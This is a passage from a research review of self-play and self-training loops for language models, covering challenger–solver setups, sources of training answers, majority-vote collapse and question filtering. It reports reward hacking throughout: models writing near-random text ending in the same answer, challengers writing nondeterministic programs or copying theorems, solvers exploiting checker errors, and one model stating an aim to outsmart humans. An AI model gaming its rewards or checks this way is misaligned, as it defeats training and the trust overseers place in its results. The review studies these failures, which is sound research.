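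A second experiment gives better evidence that the questions themselves matter. Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8B runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model trained on the vocabulary dropout questions averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the model trained on R-Zero's. Wrong labels can't easily explain that difference, since both sets had passed the same check.

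### Adding human examples or reusable skills

The remedies described so far leave the model to find new topics by itself, although Prism uses human problems to define its clusters. R-Few, the system in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, instead shows the challenger between zero and five human-written examples each time it writes a question. These examples come from a random 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of a collection of 232,000. The solver also trains on the human examples, which get extra weight, and the filter selects questions of medium difficulty from the human and generated questions together.

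In the printed formula and algorithm, R-Few's challenger has the same reward as R-Zero's, although the paper's text also describes a reward for resembling the human examples. The human examples seem to have prevented one form of reward hacking. In the comparison run of R-Zero, a count of distinct word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then recovered only because the questions got much longer. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety.

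With 5% of the human data, the 8B model averaged 56.7 on nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for General-Reasoner, which was trained on the full collection. The 4B model averaged 50.7, higher than R-Zero's 48.2 but lower than General-Reasoner's 54.3. When the challenger was not trained, the 8B model's mathematics average fell by 3 points, so the generated questions contribute. The experiments did not include a solver trained only on the same 5% of human examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better questions and how much from ordinary training on human data.

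Huang, Cheng and colleagues use a library of "skills" instead of examples from people. Each skill contains instructions for writing one type of task, a few examples and code that checks whether a task is valid. Half of the training tasks come from these skills, and a challenger writes the other half freely. When the challenger's free writing produces a new type of task at a useful difficulty, a copy of the original model turns it into another skill. The system also revises skills that produce invalid tasks and retires those whose tasks have become too easy. After five iterations, 86 skills were contributing tasks.

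They tested this on tool use, where the model has to call a program with the right arguments, and on logic puzzles. On tool use, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score rose from 60.2 to 66.7, compared with 64.1 for the same kind of loop without skills. Ministral-3-8B's score rose from 20.7 to 63.6, but the model couldn't follow the required format at first, so the gain is probably weak evidence of better reasoning. The puzzles provide the clearest evidence for structure, because the loop without skills produced too few valid puzzles to train on.

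The challenger still needed training even with skills. When Huang, Cheng and colleagues froze both the challenger and the copy of the solver that measures difficulty, the tool-use score dropped to 63.5, slightly below the score of the loop with no skills.

### How long the remedies last

Most of these tests were short. Prism ran for four iterations (80 solver updates), while R-Diverse, vocabulary dropout and Skill Self-Play each ran for five (75 solver updates for R-Diverse and the tool-use version of Skill Self-Play). R-Zero's 4B model has usually started to decline by then, so these runs can show that a remedy delays the decline, but not that it prevents it. The best evidence of a delay comes from R-Diverse, whose scores rose in every iteration at both model sizes.

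R-Few ran for 100 solver updates and claims only to postpone the plateau. Kuba and colleagues trained for much longer, at least 1,500 iterations, and say that with the quality score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they don't show how the win rate changed during training. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that PasoDoble, which trains separate challenger and solver models against each other, kept improving for hundreds of updates, longer than R-Zero did.

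Remedies that address only the variety of questions may eventually fail, since the version of R-Zero that checked only for repetition collapsed late in its ten-iteration run. R-Diverse measures repetition by solution method and might work for longer, but testing this would require a run of similar length.

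## Where the answers used for training come from

R-Zero's pseudo-labels are majority votes among the model's own answers, so they depend completely on what the model already knows. They became less accurate as the questions got harder. Other loops get their answers by running a program, reading a document or asking a separate judge. Of these, running a program depends least on what the model already knows.

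### Running a program

*Absolute Zero* builds each task from a short Python program, an input and the program's output for that input. For example, the program might sort a list and return the second number. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing.

- To predict an output, the solver gets the program and the list 5, 2, 9, and should answer 5.
- To find an input, it gets the program and the output 5. Many lists would work, so the loop runs the program on the solver's list and checks that the result is 5.
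- To infer a program, it gets some inputs with their outputs and a short description. The loop keeps half of the examples hidden and tests the solver's program on them, so memorising the visible cases isn't enough.

Python computes every output, so the challenger can't attach a wrong answer to its own task. The loop rejects programs that crash, import risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. Two runs are a fairly weak test, since a program that gives a second output on one run in ten would pass 82% of the time.

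Training on these tasks also improved performance in mathematics. A version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for code rose from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6 to 61.6 on code. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. Larger models gained more. The gain was 5.7 points at three billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2.

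The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 39.8 to 46.8. The developer's own instruction-tuned version scores 46.7, so the loop may mostly have replaced ordinary fine-tuning. That would still be useful, because the loop used no human-written tasks.

Leaving the challenger untrained lowered this model's score by 1.4 points, while training only on predicting outputs lowered it by 3.5. R-Zero's mathematics score fell by 3.7 points without a trained challenger. Mediocre questions may do less harm when their answers are certain to be right.

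Running a program checks the answer but not the reasoning that led to it. The Llama model's output on one task included a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which had no effect on the reward.

### Planting and repairing bugs

A model can also learn only a limited amount from a Python interpreter. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that someone with only an interpreter could master Python but would never learn what real software projects contain. Their loop therefore starts from existing projects, and one model both plants bugs and repairs them.

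The challenger gets a project with its dependencies installed and has to find out how to run the tests. It breaks the code, then deletes or weakens the tests that would have revealed the damage. The solver gets the broken project and the test changes it has to satisfy, and tries to repair the code. If it fails, its half-repaired version can become a new problem.

Running the tests also shows whether the bug is a fair problem. The chosen tests must pass on the original code, and enough of them must fail once the bug is added. The loop then restores the changed files one at a time, and each restoration must make at least one failing test pass. This removes changes unrelated to the bug. To prevent cheating, the loop deletes the project's history before the solver starts and puts back the original test files before grading.

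Wei and colleagues started from a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The loop raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The loop also stayed ahead of a comparison run that used the same projects but with human-written issue descriptions and existing tests. A standard run of 150 updates used 512 H100 GPUs, 448 of them just to generate attempts.

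Rewarding the challenger for difficulty worked only slightly better than rewarding any bug that passed the checks. Wei and colleagues suspect that a pass rate from eight attempts is too noisy to learn much from. The challenger's instructions mattered more. When the prompt only asked for a bug, the challenger made trivial one-line changes. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing these removals with reversals of past changes worked best. A solver that trained only on bugs from earlier runs did worse than one whose challenger kept writing new ones.

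Even with exact checks, a sufficiently clever challenger could stop the solver from learning. The difficulty reward is a rescaled version of Absolute Zero's, so with eight attempts it peaks at a pass rate of about 26%. The challenger could write a test that passes at random 26% of the time, whatever the solver does. It would earn the highest expected reward indefinitely while the solver learned nothing. Requiring the test to give the same result every time it runs on the same code wouldn't prevent this, because the test could compute a random-looking result from the code's text.

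The challenger could also settle on one skill with adjustable difficulty, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers. Wei and colleagues describe these strategies as theoretical, not observed. They advise basing the problems on varied real projects and keeping the challenger from drifting far from its original instructions.

### Taking answers from documents

For most questions outside mathematics and code, no program can check the answers. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the challenger a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents. The challenger writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, and the solver then has to answer the question. One model plays both roles, but it sees the passage only when it is the challenger.

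The approach needs documents but no existing questions or labels. The loop allows up to 1,024 attempts to get a valid question from each document. It can check whether the solver's answer matches the challenger's, but not whether the document is right or whether the challenger understood it.

One of the paper's examples shows how this could go wrong. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun, 149.6 million km. Early in training, the challenger asked only for the Moon's diameter. Later it invented a planet with perfect eclipses and asked how far it was from its star, with 149.6 million km as the correct choice. The calculation gives about 149.7 million km. The difference does no harm in a multiple-choice question, but if the solver had to give the number, an exact comparison would mark the right calculation wrong.

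The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Liu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves.

| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

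SPICE has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on general topics as well as mathematics. A fairer test removes the documents and keeps the rest of the system. This lowered the 4B model's score from 43.9 to 40.7. The choice of documents also affects what the solver learns. Training on mathematical documents alone gave average scores of 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, while training on general documents alone gave 44.4 and 37.0.

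The choice of challenger reward greatly affected the score in SPICE, unlike in the bug experiments. SPICE rewards the challenger most when half of the solver's answers are correct, and replacing this reward with Absolute Zero's rule lowered the score from 44.9 to 40.7.

### Training a judge inside the loop

A document doesn't help much with a request that has many good answers, such as writing a tactful resignation email. Kuba and colleagues used a fixed reward model as the judge for such tasks, but a solver trained this way can only learn distinctions the judge already makes. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train the judge along with the challenger and solver.

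The judge scores each answer. The solver tries to raise the score, and the challenger earns more for requests on which the solver scores badly. After each round, the judge trains on pairs of answers in which one is supposed to be better. If the judge picked the better answer itself, training would reinforce its own mistakes, so the order comes from how the loop produced the answers:

- The solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same request, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
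- An answer that the model builds up from three to five smaller subtasks ranks above one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to request $x$, the judge $J$ then trains to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability that the preferred answer is better. The loss falls as the judge scores $y^+$ further above $y^-$.

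This protects the judge from its own judgments only if the assumed order is usually right. Chu and colleagues checked the order with Claude Opus 4.8. In the first iteration, Claude agreed with it for 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger pairs but only 21.1% of the subtask pairs. The judge trains on equal numbers of each, so only about 55% of its first labels were right by this measure, which is close to chance. Agreement on the subtask pairs passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70 to 80%, while agreement on the other pairs fell to about 66% as the requests got harder.

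J-Zero improved through all ten iterations, whereas R-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. The 4B model's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, the scores reached 52.7 and 16.4 and stopped improving after about three iterations. Training the judge therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the gain on checkable tasks but about two-fifths on open-ended ones.

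A judge trained on such pairs might learn to reward signs of how the loop made an answer, such as the fuller structure that comes from combining subtasks. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring, because in a separate test of reward models, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

Despite its name, J-Zero depends on outside data, because its judge starts as an existing reward model already trained on a large set of preferences. The benefit also varies between models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

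### How a majority vote goes wrong

Voting takes the least extra work of any source of answers because the solver has to make several attempts anyway. It works well if the model's most likely answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual condition that each independent attempt has more than a 50% chance of being right. Adding votes then makes the majority answer more reliable, until it is almost always right.

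Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, with the remaining 0.1 spread over many other answers. A single attempt is right 40% of the time, but a vote over more attempts is more likely to pick the wrong answer, because the model gives that answer most often.

Training makes this worse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) derive the effect in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* If the vote chooses an answer with probability $p$ and training then fully optimises the reward for it, the new probability is

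$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous model. The probabilities of all other answers shrink in proportion. For simplicity, let $e^{1/\beta} = 2$, which doubles the odds of the chosen answer. If the vote picks the wrong answer, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and the right answer falls from 0.4 to 0.27. If the vote happens to pick the right answer, that answer rises to 0.57.

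The last column below averages over the possible results of the vote. (Ties are broken at random.)

| Attempts in the vote | Label is right | Label is the common mistake | Average chance of the right answer after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 37% | 63% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 14% | 86% | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 0.27 |

So using more compute for the vote makes both the label and the trained model worse. If the wrong answer keeps winning, the right answer's probability falls to 0.16 after two updates and 0.09 after three. Real updates are smaller than in this example, but they change the probabilities in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that the winning answer's probability approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning and each update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

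The calculation covers a single question. Real training uses thousands, and on many of them the answer the model gives most often is right, so choosing the training answers by vote can raise the average score for quite a while.

### What happens when models train on their own votes

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* using human-written problems with the answers hidden, which separates the effect of voting from the effect of bad questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 32 attempts at each problem and earned a reward for each answer that matched the majority answer.

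With two of the three training sets, the model's best scores on other competition problems roughly matched those from training with the true answers. With the third, a set of about 17,400 problems called DAPO, the score peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the score that true answers eventually gave, then collapsed. The score also collapsed after longer training on one of the other two sets.

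The reward rose sharply as the scores fell. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes a self-consistency reward, since attempts that give the same answer always agree. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping when the score on them peaks. This is sensible, but it requires some of the ground truth that voting was supposed to replace.

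The collapse doesn't always destroy the model's reasoning. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final box while its written reasoning stayed largely intact, and its scores on code and general knowledge hardly changed. Rising agreement can also be misleading before any collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracked a 7B model on 2024 competition problems and found that agreement rose much faster when the model trained on voted labels than on true ones, without a matching gain in accuracy.

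Better settings delay the collapse but don't seem to prevent it. He et al. tuned the settings for five rewards based on a model's votes or confidence, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the DAPO problems. Nearly all settings eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable ones collapsed after around 1,000 steps. The voting reward was among the slower ones to fail. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, and rewarding low uncertainty at each token led to repetition.

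They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a confidence reward instead of a vote. In 22 cases, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already favoured, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three, its favoured answer changed between right and wrong.

Over 600 steps, training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the voted labels was correct, yet the model's scores on two other sets of problems had improved. Training a model to give its most common answer more often can evidently help on questions where that answer is right, even if the training answers are wrong. This may partly explain why R-Zero kept improving for a while as its labels became less accurate.

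How much a model can learn from poor labels also depends on what it learned earlier. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* When the models were trained on 1,024 problems with answers chosen by majority vote, only the Qwen models specialised for mathematics made lasting gains in mathematics and science. A general Qwen model with three billion parameters improved at science at first but collapsed after 500 steps.

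Another experiment replaced some true answers with the model's own most common mistake, the kind of error a vote makes. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models got worse results once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. Unlike these fixed labels, voted labels change with the model during training, so their accuracy can keep falling.

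Rahman and colleagues repaired the weakness in Llama-3.2-3B. They trained the base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on about 43,500 problems with worked reasoning, after which voting produced clear gains. Using only the final solutions to the same problems didn't work. But they had selected worked examples with correct answers, so the training still relied on ground truth, at an earlier stage.

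Researchers have also tried to make the vote safer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which is meant to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. The reward still comes from the model's own answers, so TTRL-Guard can't guarantee that the majority is right.

### Checking has to be easier than solving

The solver can learn from answers that are more reliable than its own. Running tests is much easier than repairing a program, so the tests remain a reliable check as the repairs get harder. SPICE gives the challenger's answers a similar advantage by letting only the challenger read the document. J-Zero tries to create this advantage by splitting requests into easier parts, but its low agreement with Claude in the first iteration suggests that this doesn't work until the solver can handle the parts.

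A vote among 32 attempts is also more reliable at first than a single attempt, on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Training removes this advantage by making the attempts agree, and when they all give the same answer, a vote produces the same result as a single attempt.

A model can sometimes check its own work if checking is easy enough. He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination takes a search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. The same model judged each attempt, and its verdict determined the solver's reward. After about 200 steps, the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the solver was exploiting the checker's mistakes. They then recovered, while the share of actually correct solutions kept rising. The instruction-tuned 1.7B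 model improved from just over 60% to over 80%, but the base model improved with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

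## How filtering the questions affects stability

R-Zero's filter selects questions by pass rate, and removing it lowered the mathematics score by less than a point. A filter can also check whether a question has a definite answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied this kind of filter and the rewards separately to find out which keeps a loop stable.

### Seven combinations of filter and reward

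One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles in a loop similar to Absolute Zero's. The challenger wrote a short Python function and an input, and the solver had to predict the output. The filter ran each program twice and admitted the task only if the program finished without an error and gave the same output both times. Without the filter, the loop admitted anything it could parse.

Pu and colleagues gave the solver one of two rewards. The ground-truth reward was 1 if an attempt matched Python's output. The self-consistency reward was the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, so an answer that appeared 12 times received 0.75 whether or not it was right. The challenger's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the challenger had claimed.

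The experiment was repeated on a simplified version of this task, which uses a small invented language with 15 operators and two integer variables. Every valid expression has exactly one integer result. If the loop collapses here too, the quirks of Python can't be the only cause.

| Filter | Challenger's reward based on | Solver's reward | Python task | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Ground truth | Ground truth | 0.71 | 0.61 |
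| On | Ground truth | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Ground truth | Ground truth | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Ground truth | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Ground truth | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Untrained model | | | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

On the Python task, every run that used the filter improved, while every run without it fell to almost zero. The same split appeared on separate tests of predicting inputs and writing code. With the filter on, replacing the ground-truth reward with self-consistency lowered the score by only four points. A self-consistency reward contains no information about Python, so much of the rise from 0.14 probably comes from the model learning to reliably produce correctly formatted answers that it could already work out.

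Results on the twin task were more mixed. Without the filter, the runs with a self-consistency reward collapsed, but those with a ground-truth reward stayed near their starting level. The filter's benefit is also harder to see, because the filtered runs finished only seven to ten points above the untrained model, and each score is based on 150 expressions, with a margin of error of about eight points.

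### Two routes to collapse

The runs with a self-consistency reward collapsed because the solver's attempts came to agree on wrong answers. For example, Rahman and colleagues trained a Qwen model with three billion parameters on science questions using majority votes. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution and another about the maximum speed of a wheel, the model's reasoning reached the right answers, 68.4 g and $\tau_0/k$, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. All the other attempts also answered 0, so every attempt earned the full reward. The model in *Co-rewarding* learned to answer 0 to mathematics problems in the same way.

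The proof by He and colleagues covers one question at a time, so it doesn't explain why a single answer took over unrelated questions. A likely reason is that always answering 0 guarantees agreement on every question, including those where honest attempts would disagree. If 16 attempts at an ill-posed task give 16 different answers, each gets a reward of 1/16, and if all of them switched to 0, each would get 1. On a clear task where 14 attempts already agree, each of those gets 14/16, so switching would gain much less. This would explain why removing ill-posed tasks helps so much.

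Pu and colleagues measure the problem as the gap between the self-consistency reward and the solver's true accuracy. A gap of 1 means that all the attempts agree and all are wrong. Both unfiltered Python runs with a self-consistency reward reached a gap of 1 within about 200 steps. At that point GRPO can't correct the mistake, because every attempt gets the same reward.

Measuring the gap requires the true answers. Without them, a sudden jump in the penalty for drifting from the original model may be a warning sign. Shafayat and colleagues saw such a jump at about the time accuracy collapsed.

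The unfiltered Python runs with a ground-truth reward collapsed for a different reason. The challenger wrote programs whose output depended on things the solver couldn't know, such as the random order in which Python may list the members of a set. Running such a program again can give a different output, so the answer used for grading is partly random. The challenger's reward encourages these programs because it is highest when the solver always fails. The challenger can't write them in the twin language, which explains why the ground-truth runs in that language didn't collapse.

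Surprisingly, among the unfiltered Python runs with a self-consistency reward for the solver, the run whose challenger had access to the ground truth collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the challenger writing cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could more easily converge on a shared answer. A challenger graded against its own claims has less incentive to write clean programs, because it can earn the full reward by claiming a wrong output.

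The explanation doesn't fit well with Pu and colleagues' other results. They argue elsewhere that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, and the filtered runs, which used only programs that had passed the check, didn't collapse. On the twin task, the run with the better-informed challenger also ended up less damaged, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. They report one result for each combination, so the difference in speed could be due to chance.

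### Letting some bad tasks through

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the filter has to be by admitting a random share of the Python tasks that failed the check. They call this share the leak rate. They ran the test on the version of the loop in which neither reward uses ground truth.

The results show two thresholds in the leak rate. At 5%, the gap between reward and true accuracy on the training tasks jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader score that averaged in other kinds of task did not reflect this collapse, since it was still slightly above its starting value at 40% and dropped below it only at 70%.

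The early jump in the gap may not mean the solver had started to go wrong. Many leaked tasks have no correct answer, so they widen the gap even if the solver behaves as before. Leaked tasks can also make up a much larger share of the training set than the leak rate. If four in five of the challenger's tasks failed the check, letting 5% of those through would make them 17% of the admitted tasks, and letting 40% through would make them 62%.

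Loosening the filter later in training didn't help either. In one run, Pu and colleagues kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy kept pace with the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 in the strict run. The same leak did almost no harm when present from the start, so either the solver becomes more vulnerable as training goes on or the results vary a lot between runs.

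Even the stable runs eventually stopped improving. The one with ground truth in both rewards learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until about step 440 as it reused stored tasks. Late in the strict run of the leak experiment, less than 1% of what the challenger wrote entered the training set. Leak rates of up to 20% didn't raise this share, so the main obstacle was probably finding tasks of the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

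### Whether filtering matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep a loop stable under any of the rewards they tried, and that none of these rewards is enough without it. But in the twin task, a ground-truth reward prevented collapse with no filter, which contradicts the second claim. They reply that the twin language already rules out ambiguous outputs, as a filter would. That seems right, but it supports the slightly different conclusion that a loop needs tasks with definite answers, whether or not a filter provides them.

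The claim that a filter is enough is also doubtful outside their setting. Their runs lasted at most 700 steps, but the most stable majority-vote runs by He and colleagues took about 1,000 steps to collapse on human-written mathematics problems. *Co-rewarding* reports similar collapses on two existing sets of mathematics problems. Nearly all of these problems presumably had definite answers, so training with a self-consistency reward can eventually collapse even when the questions are well-posed.

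The experiment is also not a clean comparison of filtering and rewards, because the filter runs every program and so brings in outside information even when neither reward does. A mathematics question in ordinary language has no equally easy check, and Li, Huang and colleagues had to use a stronger model to find and repair R-Zero's invalid questions. The results of Pu and colleagues probably apply to other loops whose tasks a computer can run, but they are much weaker evidence about loops where only a model can check whether a question makes sense. They also come from a single model with four billion parameters.

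When the filter stays the same, the challenger's reward can still affect how much the solver learns. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses Absolute Zero's loop and execution checks but changes what the challenger earns. For each task, it calculates the gradient $g$, which gives the direction in which training on the task's solution would change the solver. It then compares $g$ with the gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ for a set of reference problems:

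$$r = \cos(g, g_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

The reward is close to 1 if training on the task would change the solver in the same direction as training on the reference problems, and close to 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Two equally difficult tasks can therefore receive very different rewards.

Over three runs, Absolute Zero's reward gave average scores of 56.9 on coding and 47.7 on mathematics, while the version that used 32 mathematics problems as the reference averaged 58.4 and 50.4. The mathematics scores varied by almost three points between runs, and the reference problems gave this version some outside help.

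A reward can also make the questions worse even when they pass the filter. In a version of *CompassPlay* for theorems in Lean, the reference was the proof of a theorem in the challenger's prompt. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies of the one in the prompt. Reducing the reward for theorems worded like the one in the prompt suppressed the copying. In a single run, training with this change solved as many theorems as training with a difficulty reward had solved in 150 iterations, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours.

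### Learnable information

A filter can keep bad tasks out, but it can't make the challenger produce anything new. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that loops stall because their data stops offering the solver more to learn. They measure this with epiplexity, a quantity based on data compression. Suppose a model $P$ has to summarise a training set $X$ as briefly as possible. The total length is the description of the model plus whatever the model still fails to predict:

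$$\min_{P}\left\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}$$

The minimum is over models with a fixed budget of parameters and computing time. Epiplexity is the value of $|P|$ at the minimum, and it measures the patterns worth learning. The other term measures the remaining randomness, which is whatever a model within that budget can't predict. A thousand copies of the same sum have little of either, while a list of random digits has a lot of randomness but almost no epiplexity. Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data and adding up how much easier each token becomes to predict between when the model first sees it and the end of training.

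They recommend improving the challenger and the source of feedback along with the solver, giving the model more parameters or thinking time as the data becomes richer, and having the loop search for outside material that suits the solver's current level. They didn't build a loop with these features, so it's unknown whether the changes would prevent a plateau.

Liu, Qi and colleagues did test whether epiplexity grows during training. They ran Absolute Zero's method on a model with three billion parameters for nine iterations. The solver's reward rose on all three types of task, but epiplexity fluctuated. For tasks where the solver must infer a program, it was about 76,000 bits in some iterations and about 460,000 in others. They take this as evidence that reward can rise without real progress.

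The large jumps may instead come from how the method makes its estimate. It uses whichever training epoch gives the shortest total description, so a small change in the data could switch the chosen epoch and change the estimate sharply. That would fit the results, since all nine values for each type of task fall close to one of two levels. The other experiment found more epiplexity in tasks from stronger challengers, which is plausible but doesn't show that a solver improves more by training on them.

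Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use the name "learnable information gain" for a simpler quantity. After each round, they fit a small language model with 160 million parameters to the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how much harder the next round's data is for it to predict:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

Here $D_t$ is the data from round $t$, and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average negative log-probability per token under the model fitted to round $t-1$. If that model fits perfectly, $C_t$ equals the statistical distance (KL divergence) between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. A value near zero suggests the new round contains little that wasn't in the last one. Wang and colleagues predict that accuracy will then level off and eventually fall.

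The experiment covered six training methods over 15 rounds. In all six, $C_t$ fell below a tenth of its initial value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. In the simplest loop, this happened in round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 before falling to 28.9% by round 15. Over the same period, Pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell by almost half. This loop graded answers against the ground truth, so wrong pseudo-labels can't explain the decline.

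$C_t$ works fairly well as a signal to stop. Stopping after two consecutive rounds below the threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3% across the six methods, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved gave 47.0%, so the main advantage of $C_t$ is that it doesn't need labelled problems.

$C_t$ measures novelty, but new material isn't always worth learning. If the challenger began writing garbled questions, $C_t$ would rise because the small model would predict them poorly. Epiplexity is designed to exclude such noise. The warning can also come too late when the task changes. After a switch from mathematics to code, it came two rounds after the peak unless Wang and colleagues refitted the small model to the new task.

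They also prove a limit on what a closed loop can gain. If $P_t$ is the model at round $t$ and $X$ is the ability it is trying to acquire, then

$$I(P_{t+1}; X) \leq I(P_t; X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The proof assumes that neither writing nor training uses any outside signal about $X$. Running a program breaks this assumption, so the limit doesn't apply to the filtered loops of Pu and colleagues. Even where it does apply, it leaves room for improvement, because a model can contain information that it can't yet use. The rules of multiplication determine every product, but someone who knows the rules can still get much better at multiplying.

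### The solver-verifier gap

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traces the plateau to the model's ability to judge its own answers. The method has no challenger and uses a fixed set of problems. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, scores them and discards the low-scoring ones. It then trains on the remaining answer it is least uncertain about, after adjusting for length.

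The theory compares two uncertainties. $U_s$ is the average negative log-probability of a single answer from the model, and $U_v$ is the same for the selected answers. Lower values are supposed to mean greater ability. Learning depends on the gap between them, $G = U_s - U_v$:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta(kG - b)$$

The constants $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap drives learning, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ because the solver is assumed to improve faster than the selection does. The solution is

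$$G(t) \approx \left(G_0 - \tfrac{b}{k}\right)e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t} + \tfrac{b}{k}$$

so progress is fast at first and then fades away exponentially. Suppose the gap starts at 10, $b$ is zero and the solver improves twice as fast as the selection. By the time the gap closes, $U_s$ has fallen by 20 and $U_v$ by 10. If the selection hadn't improved at all, $U_s$ would have fallen by only 10. A model that starts out much better at choosing answers than at writing them can therefore improve further.

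Sun and colleagues trained several small models for ten epochs. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%. Exponential curves fitted the uncertainties well, with an $R^2$ above 0.9 for Phi-4-mini, but this is weak evidence for the theory because an exponential would fit almost any curve that falls quickly and then flattens.

Sun and colleagues also tested a more distinctive prediction, that a fixed amount of outside help should be equally useful whenever it arrives. They added answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, in the first epoch, in the eighth epoch or evenly throughout training. The final scores differed by at most 2.2 points, which they count as support. But the help made little difference in most cases, so its timing couldn't matter much. In the case where it helped most, Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, early help added 4.3 points and late help only 2.2.

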